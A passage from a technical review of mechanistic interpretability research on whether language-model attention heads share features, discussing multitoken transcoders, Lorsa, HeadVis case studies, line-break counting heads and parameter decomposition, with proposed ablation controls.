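Redundant heads could produce a gap of this size by themselves. Suppose two heads both carry the rule [keep] … [in] → [mind], and each adds 10 times its attention weight to "mind". In one text their weights on "keep" are 0.9 and 0.6, and in another they are 0.6 and 0.9. Either head would be enough to predict "mind", but the transcoder has to reproduce the layer's output, which is 15 in both texts. One feature with equal loadings on the two heads reproduces it exactly. A feature that uses only head 1 always writes 50% more in the first text than in the second, so the single-head transcoder needs another feature for head 2. Three or four redundant heads could need three or four features.

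This works only if the heads' patterns differ. If the patterns were always proportional, a larger loading on one head would have the same effect as loadings on both.

There is some evidence of redundancy in induction. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" after the second "Aunt" in a text about visiting Aunt Sally. When they removed features for names of aunts and uncles from the attention scores of the heads most involved, roughly 3–10% of all heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. When they also froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. However, this redundancy is across layers, and each transcoder covers only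 one layer.

A mixture can also outperform a single-head transcoder by subtracting patterns. The transcoders contained many features that attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. If such a feature has an activation of 5 on both tokens and loadings of equal size, it moves 5 − 5 = 0. If only the current token activates it, it moves 5. It therefore detects a change from one token to the next, for which a single-head transcoder would need two features. The original heads may cancel each other in this way, as they do in the skip-trigram and regression models, or the transcoder may subtract only because this helps to fit the output.

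In another experiment, Jermyn and colleagues found that training can produce cancellation with no apparent purpose. They decomposed the scores behind attention patterns into features that could add to or subtract from the scores of several heads. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the decomposition's accuracy. The rest tended to cancel, since half added to the scores and half subtracted, and they did not affect the error.

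A feature can also load on head 2 even if head 2 moves other information, because the transcoder uses the original heads' attention patterns but not their OV circuits.

Finally, each transcoder feature moves a single number, while a copying head moves many dimensions at once, so the transcoder has to split such a head into many features. If two heads copy, whether jointly or redundantly, each of these features may have loadings on both, and one relation between heads then looks like hundreds of shared features. When Jermyn and colleagues clustered the features, cluster sizes followed a smooth power law however many clusters they asked for, so the typical width of a feature isn't obvious from the data. They had expected many small clusters for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying.

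Different controls could separate these explanations:

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads are redundant | Remove the feature from one head's output in the original model | The prediction survives |
| Subtraction helps to fit the output | Allow only positive loadings | The gap shrinks |
| Features borrow patterns | Check what each head's own OV circuit moves | Some heads with large loadings don't carry the feature |
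| Broad behaviours are in pieces | Let one feature move several dimensions | Many multi-head features merge into a few |

These are suggestions rather than published results, although the team does see value in trying transcoders with wider features. The second control would also exclude heads that really cancel, so it needs to be combined with the first. For the third, Kamath and colleagues already compute a suitable quantity. They measure how much of the connection between a source feature with direction $v_s$ and a target feature with direction $v_t$ runs through head $h$:

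$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{T}\, W^h_{OV}\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ts}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two activations, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. This expression uses the model's own OV circuit, so a head that attends to the right token but moves unrelated information gets a value near zero.

It would also help to run the whole comparison on a layer known to have no shared features, such as a gated attention block that carries one skip-trigram per head. Any gap there would measure the method's bias towards mixtures.

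The odd attention of the single-head features is harder to attribute to redundancy. A feature that uses one head inherits that head's entire pattern, including attention that serves some other purpose. For example, if the head attends to "France" from "speak" for one rule and from "Tuesday" for another, the feature for "France" is moved to both tokens. A mixture can remove it from "Tuesday" by subtracting a second head that attends only from there. If the second head's OV circuit writes the opposite of the first head's, the two compute a relation that neither computes alone. If it doesn't, the mixture only makes the layer's attention look cleaner than it is. Checking the OV circuits for a few such features would show which is the case and take fairly little work.

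### An autoencoder for two layers

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for features shared across layers. They trained SAEs on value vectors, the 64 or so numbers that a head computes from each token before applying its attention weights. One SAE covered all the heads in layer 4, another those in layer 10, and a third both layers. They chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads.

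At equal error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined. With the same number of active features, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. The team considers this significant evidence that some attention representations extend across layers.

But this result is weaker evidence that heads in different layers compute something together. The residual stream at layer 10 still contains what it contained at layer 4, except for what the layers in between have changed. If both layers' heads extract the fact that a token is "France", the separate SAEs use one feature each, while the joint SAE uses one in total. Complete overlap would therefore halve the number of active features, which is about what the team observed. The number would halve even if the heads in layer 4 and layer 10 moved the information to different places for different reasons, because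 value vectors contain nothing about where a head attends.

A joint SAE trained on the residual streams at the two layers would be a useful comparison. If it saved just as much, the effect would probably come from the stream persisting between layers rather than from the heads.

The error comparison has a smaller problem. To combine the errors of the separate SAEs, the team added them and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If these errors are fractions of unexplained variance and both layers have equal variance, the right divisor is 2, and using $\sqrt{2}$ overstates the separate SAEs' combined error by 41%. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ would be correct for some other ways of normalising the errors, but the write-up doesn't specify which one it uses.

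### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, also replaces a layer with many simpler heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Lorsa modules for every layer of two language models. This is a different team from the one that ran the regression experiments. We can call the new heads units to distinguish them from the original ones.

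Each unit has an OV circuit of rank 1. It reads one number from every source, averages these numbers with its attention weights and writes the result along one output direction:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output} = z_i\, w_o$$

At each token, only the units with the largest $z_i$ contribute to the layer's output. Training minimises the difference between the sum of their contributions and the original layer's output.

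| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Each QK circuit is as wide as an original head's and is shared by a group of 64 or 128 units. He et al. would have preferred narrower, separate circuits, but performance dropped sharply when the circuits were narrower than the originals or when there were fewer circuits than original heads. A group of units is therefore almost the same as an ordinary head, except that only some of its output dimensions are active at a time.

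Unlike a multitoken transcoder, Lorsa learns its own patterns with a softmax, so a unit can't subtract one pattern from another.

One of the paper's ablations resembles Anthropic's single-head comparison. In it, He and colleagues trained a version with fixed copies of the original QK circuits, which restricts every unit to the attention pattern of one original head. This left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% when the units learned their patterns from random starting weights. They conclude that the learned circuits capture something missing from the original ones. But the difference in unexplained variance seems small next to the factor of 2 to 4 in the transcoder experiment.

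The two results are not directly comparable because one measures error and the other measures the number of active features at equal error, and a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in features. A newly learned softmax pattern also differs from a mixture of old ones. Still, most of this model's attention output can be described without combining patterns.

The units were about as interpretable as SAE features. GPT-4o wrote explanations of what made each unit or feature active, then used those explanations to predict its activity. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Some units performed narrower versions of known functions, such as induction only for "you" or only for last names.

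In Llama-3.1-8B, three one-dimensional units fetch the first number in the arithmetic prompt "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. The operand is therefore spread over several units even after the decomposition, so one unit may not correspond to one feature.

### From units back to the original heads

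To find out which heads each unit came from, He and colleagues expressed the original heads' outputs in terms of the units' outputs and averaged the contributions over more than a million tokens. They then counted how many original heads it took to account for more than 90% of each unit in Pythia-160M:

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1/2 |
| 2 | about 1/4 |
| 3 | about 1/8 |
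| more than 3 | about 1/8 |

By this count, about half of the units span at least two heads. The main text of the same paper gives the share as about 25%, which matches the appendix only if that figure is for units that need three or more heads. The appendix is the better source because it gives the full distribution and its definition.

The method measures how much each head contributes to a unit, not whether that contribution is necessary, so neither figure is the proportion of shared features in the strict sense. If one head supplies 85% of a unit and another supplies 15%, the method counts two heads, although the unit might work almost as well without the second.

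The paper's induction unit for "you" draws almost equally on heads 0 and 7 of layer 5, but this doesn't show that the two heads share the relation. When the team tested every original head for induction in general, both had an effect, with scores of 4.00 for head 0 and 0.62 for head 7, so they may well carry the same relation in parallel. To show that they share it, one would have to find texts where removing either head alone makes the model fail to predict "you".

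The count can also be too low. In the small regression example, one head wrote 5.50 and the other wrote −4.50, for a total of 1.00. The first head's contribution is 550% of the total, so it passes the 90% threshold alone. If the contributions keep their signs, the method would count one head for a computation that needs two.

Cutting broad behaviours into pieces also complicates these tests. If two original heads have the same attention pattern, the division of dimensions between them can be arbitrary, so a unit that picks out one meaningful direction will usually draw on both. The number of such units is therefore weak evidence about whether the model combines different attention patterns.

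He et al. list other reasons to believe in attention superposition, including heads with several unrelated functions and the failure to interpret most heads in GPT-2. Both observations could also hold if heads were polysemantic but shared no features. More relevantly, they note that several heads often contribute to one SAE feature of the attention output, but here too the heads may be redundant.

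### Later versions and uses

In the ICLR version of the Lorsa paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a new type of unit that does induction on characters inside tokens. Most units in the original experiments were inactive, a problem that also affected the team's SAEs for attention outputs. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to a mismatch between random initial weights and attention outputs, which lie mostly in a lower-dimensional subspace. Initializing each group of units from one original head's QK weights and active dimensions greatly reduced dead parameters and improved reconstruction. This initialization might also make units more likely to stay with a single head, so a new count of heads per unit would have to account for it.

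OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team that developed Lorsa, has since applied it to a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates the release to April 2026. The replacement model combines Lorsa with transcoders for the MLP layers, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users see which pairs of features cause a unit to attend from one position to another. This makes individual units easier to study, but it doesn't test whether the original heads depended on one another.

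In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic traced attention using SAEs trained on the residual stream. They decided against multitoken transcoders after finding that the transcoders' errors accumulated from layer to layer until error terms dominated the results. SAEs trained on attention outputs had the same problem. With residual-stream SAEs, several heads in one layer can still carry a single connection between features.

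In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of a feature spread across heads. They criticise attention-output SAEs, multitoken transcoders and Lorsa for giving each feature a single output direction, which splits copying into many features when it may be better to treat it as one. The QK side also remains hard to interpret, because the attention patterns still come from high-rank circuits. They suggest applying these methods to a few early-layer heads whose behaviour researchers already understand. If a method spread a behaviour over several heads when one was known to do it alone, that would reveal a flaw that the comparisons on whole layers can't.

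## The search for a confirmed example in a language model

Jermyn and colleagues measured the gap between single-head and ordinary transcoders over a whole layer, so their result doesn't identify any particular relation that several heads compute together. One well-understood example would be stronger evidence. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues had "no confirmed example in a real LLM", but they describe two kinds they would like to see.

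One is a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when we view a few heads together. The "at bay" example is a small case of this, since neither head's output makes much sense without the other's.

They would also like to see a feature hidden in the weak activations of many heads, like a feature for Hebrew text that earlier work found among neurons. Suppose a layer has 20 heads, and each puts 5% of its attention on "France" when the current token is "speak". A head that would add 10 to the logit of "French" at full attention then adds only 0.5, but the 20 heads together add 10. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, this gives "French" a probability above 99%. Yet the texts on which each head attends most strongly would show 20 other behaviours, and none of them might include "France".

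Ablating one of these heads would lower the logit to 9.5 and leave the probability of "French" above 99%. With ten of them ablated, the probability would still be 60%. A hidden feature of this kind therefore wouldn't be a shared feature in the strict sense.

Luger and colleagues would build the next toy model only after finding a real example, so that the model has something to reproduce.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

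Many texts have a fixed line width, so a language model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

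The counting starts in the first layer (layer 0). Each of the important heads attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens, then attends to the previous four to eight. Tokens average about four characters, so this head contributes an estimate of about 16 characters early in the line and 32 to 48 later, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Alone, it does little more than roughly distinguish the beginning of a line from the rest. Other heads switch at other points, so the sum of the heads' outputs is more precise. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The heads in the second layer also use the first layer's estimate and refine it.

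Later "boundary heads" compare the count with the line width. The QK circuit of a boundary head matches each count with a slightly larger width, so the head attends most to the previous newline when a certain number of characters remain. As the end of the line approaches, this attention rises and then falls again. The head therefore writes nearly the same output at two different distances. One of the heads can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, for example. A second head with its peak elsewhere resolves the ambiguity, as in this table with invented attention weights:

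| Characters remaining | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 17 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Head A alone doesn't distinguish 5 from 17, and head B alone doesn't distinguish 5 from 11, but each row has a different pair of weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, three boundary heads in one layer divide the distances in roughly this way. Each head's output lies almost on a line, but the sum of the three outputs follows a two-dimensional curve on which the distances are evenly spaced.

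Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model needs several heads for this. A head can only average and linearly transform its inputs, so it can't produce a more sharply curved representation than those inputs contain. After finding one boundary head, they correctly predicted that there would be others.

Luger and colleagues exclude the line-breaking heads because each is interpretable on its own. For example, "about 11 characters remain" describes head A fairly completely. The heads could still share a feature in the sense of this reference, since no single head measures the distance to the end of the line precisely across the whole range. That depends on whether we count the distance as one feature in three heads, or count "about 5 left" and "about 11 left" as separate features with one head each. Gurnee and colleagues find both descriptions useful, one as a continuous curve and the other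 as a family of discrete features.

The published ablations don't settle the matter either, because they remove directions of the residual stream rather than individual heads. Removing the directions that carry the character count, or those that carry the remaining distance, worsens the model's predictions mainly where the next token is a newline. So the model uses this information, but we can't tell from this result which heads it could do without. Several layers also contain similar groups of about three boundary heads, which might compensate for one another.

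The same arrangement may not be common elsewhere. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three other models' representations of bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found such curves when the model could compute the quantity from the identity of a single token. When the model had to combine information from several positions, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

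### Three heads examined with HeadVis

HeadVis displays where a head attends across many texts and breaks each attention score down into pairs of features. Luger and colleagues used it on several heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one of the early heads that compute line width by attending from one newline to the previous one.

This head also does two other things. The model's tokenizer splits long words and years into pieces, and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret" and from "776" to "1" in 1776. The team collected the token pairs with the largest outputs and plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main directions of variation. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots, so the team is fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

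The tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. But when the team varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, which leaves the 13 years from 1987 to 1999 unexplained. Another head may handle them, in which case the two heads divide the years between them and don't share a feature. Several heads may each attend weakly to the "1", which would be a small case of a hidden feature. Or the model may not need this link for recent years. Anthropic's internal version of HeadVis can rank all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, so it would be easy to check which ones attend from "990" to "1".

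The newline behaviour probably does involve other heads, because Gurnee and colleagues found that the model computes line width with a distributed algorithm like the one for counting characters. It is unknown whether the behaviours for words and years also involve other heads. Luger and colleagues propose splitting the head into three new heads that each isolate one behaviour and together reproduce the original output. A successful split would confirm that the head is polysemantic, but it wouldn't test for sharing, because it could succeed even if other heads carried parts of the same three features.

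Another head was already known to select the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were such questions. It attends to content relevant to what the model is about to write, including sentiment labels and lines of dialogue, and copies it. Each setting activates different features, yet the head's queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud. The features for relevant content are almost orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. For the years behaviour, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

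The team's best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description exact enough to test on the rest. If it is this broad, the behaviour may need a high rank, possibly higher than a single head can provide. In that case other heads would have to take part, as in nearest-neighbour search. The case study doesn't measure the rank or test other heads, and Luger and colleagues leave open whether this feature is in superposition across several heads.

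A third head shows how two heads can seem to share a feature when they don't. It attends from a country to places that don't belong to it. In 98% of 185 constructed sentences that each listed four of a country's cities and one foreign city, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. Its attention in ordinary text was harder to explain. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The team found that an earlier head had moved Zambia-related information to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

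The odd attention makes sense only when we look at both heads together. But the heads work one after the other and each has its own function, so this is composition rather than sharing.

The case studies could also have missed some forms of sharing. Luger and colleagues examined one pair of tokens at a time, so they would not have seen effects that depend on competition in the softmax, such as the cancelling algorithm for skip-trigrams.

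### Name movers and previous-token heads

Greenspan and Wynroe originally planned to look for sharing in a real model. They started with the name-mover heads, which copy a name to the end of sentences like the one about John and Mary. The task was awkward because moving a name looks like a single feature but is complicated enough to contain several. Heads that copy the same name may also be redundant.

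In an online discussion in 2023, Chris Olah gave previous-token attention as an especially clear example of an attentional feature that typically has its own head. He based this on casual inspection and thought the pattern was clearest in larger models. He still expected some superposition in attention. He guessed that sufficiently important features get their own heads if the model has enough capacity, while the rest gradually become more mixed. If he is right, previous-token attention is among the features least likely to be shared between heads.

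### Weights that span several heads

However, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that previous-token attention is distributed across heads in a small language model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads each. The study dates from April 2026, a month before HeadVis, but the preprint appeared only in October.

The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one. A second network estimates which pieces matter at each token. Training keeps the number of important pieces small and requires that the model still work when the others are partly or fully removed in any combination, including harmful ones found by an optimiser. This requirement helps detect cancellation. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged,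 but removing only one shifts it by 5, so the method counts both as important.

One query matrix serves all six heads in a layer, so a single piece of it can affect every head, and the same is true of the keys. The score of head $h$ from position $i$ to position $j$ is a sum over pairs of query pieces $c$ and key pieces $c'$:

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u^h_c \cdot R_{i-j}\,u^h_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

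Here $v$ is the direction that a piece reads, $u^h$ is what it writes in head $h$, and $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. Only the middle factor depends on the head, so all the heads use the same measurements of the two tokens but weight them differently.

In the second layer, most query and key pieces have nonzero weights in every head. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, and it is unsurprising because the pieces span all heads by default. The ablation is better evidence. One query piece and one key piece are important at almost every token (96.7% and 99.8%), and their interaction favours recent tokens in several heads. When the researchers removed this query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on average attention.

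This shows that several heads depend on the same piece of the weights. It doesn't show that the heads depend on one another, because three different arrangements would give the same result:

| Arrangement of two heads | Remove one head | Remove both heads | Remove their common query piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each moves different information | Only its own information is lost | All is lost | All is lost |
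| Both do the same job | Nothing is lost | All is lost | All is lost |
| Neither is enough alone | All is lost | All is lost | All is lost |

The ablation corresponds to the last column, where the rows are identical. The OV circuits are weak evidence for the first row. The heads mostly read from subspaces that overlap about as much as random ones, or slightly less, so they seem to fetch different information from the same recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this lets the layer move more information than one head could carry.

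If so, the head width may make the division necessary. The residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head has a width of 128, so copying everything from the previous token would take all six heads. Five seem to take part, so they can copy at most 640 dimensions. We could call this one very broad feature in five heads or five features with a common condition. Either way, it isn't the kind of example Luger and colleagues want, because the main previous-token head is easy to recognise on its own. About 60% of its attention goes to the previous token. It also attends to punctuation and other boundaries, so it is less crisp than Olah's description suggests.

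A narrower behaviour in the same layer seems a more promising candidate. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with a key piece for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it", so the model can detect phrases like "there is". The interaction between the verbs and "it" is strongest in one head, weaker in a second and almost absent in the other four. A verb often attends even to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues support this account with weights, attention patterns and example texts, but don't remove the two heads separately.

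The decomposition is also imperfect. When the researchers kept only the pieces marked as important, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached losses in that range after about 8–12% of its training. The researchers also avoid calling their result "attention head superposition". They reserve that term for layers that perform more computations than there are heads sharing them, which may not be the case here.

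### Tests for a claimed example

A claim would be convincing only if its description of the relation predicted the heads' behaviour on new text. Testing this requires both constructed prompts and ordinary text. Varying the year in a prompt revealed a limit at 1986 that ordinary examples had not shown. The rule about foreign cities worked on constructed sentences but did not explain many ordinary ones.

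The next step would be to remove the relation from one head at a time. Ablating a whole head also removes everything else it does, which is a serious problem if heads are polysemantic. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues is more precise because it lets us set $u^h_c$ to zero in one head and leave it unchanged in the others. For "there is", one could zero it in the stronger head, then in the weaker one, then in both, and measure the predictions after the verb each time. The feature is shared if the predictions depend on both contributions. The experiment should record logits as well as accuracy, and be repeated with later attention patterns frozen in case later heads compensate. Nobody has published results from this experiment yet.

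Showing that a small group of components can produce the right answer isn't enough. For the prompt "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. But when an optimiser chose how much of each of the other pieces to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six pieces couldn't suppress other parts of the model that favour different words. Under the same test, a group of 150 pieces gave "her" a probability of 0.443.

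Ablations also need random controls, particularly for large groups of heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares groups of heads involved in induction with matched random groups. In GPT-2-large, one induction group contained 184 of the 720 heads. Removing it eliminated slightly more than the whole induction effect (108.5%), but removing the random groups eliminated 20–24%. The ablation also gives little evidence about any one behaviour, because it badly damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text. The loss there increased by 4.8 nats, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 120.

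Before calling a head unreadable on its own, researchers should also look at its features. One head in HeadVis attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", which seems odd from the tokens alone. The features show that the head matches the "ee" sound and copies the line break, so this is ordinary induction on rhymes in a single head. If two heads remain unreadable after such checks, they count as one wider head unless their attention patterns differ.

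A feature hidden in many weak activations needs a different test, because removing one head would barely change the output. One could remove the feature's contribution from 5, 10 and then 15 heads and compare the results with equally large changes in random directions. In the example with 20 heads, the probability of "French" would fall from above 99% to 95%, then 60%, then 11%, while the random changes should have much less effect.
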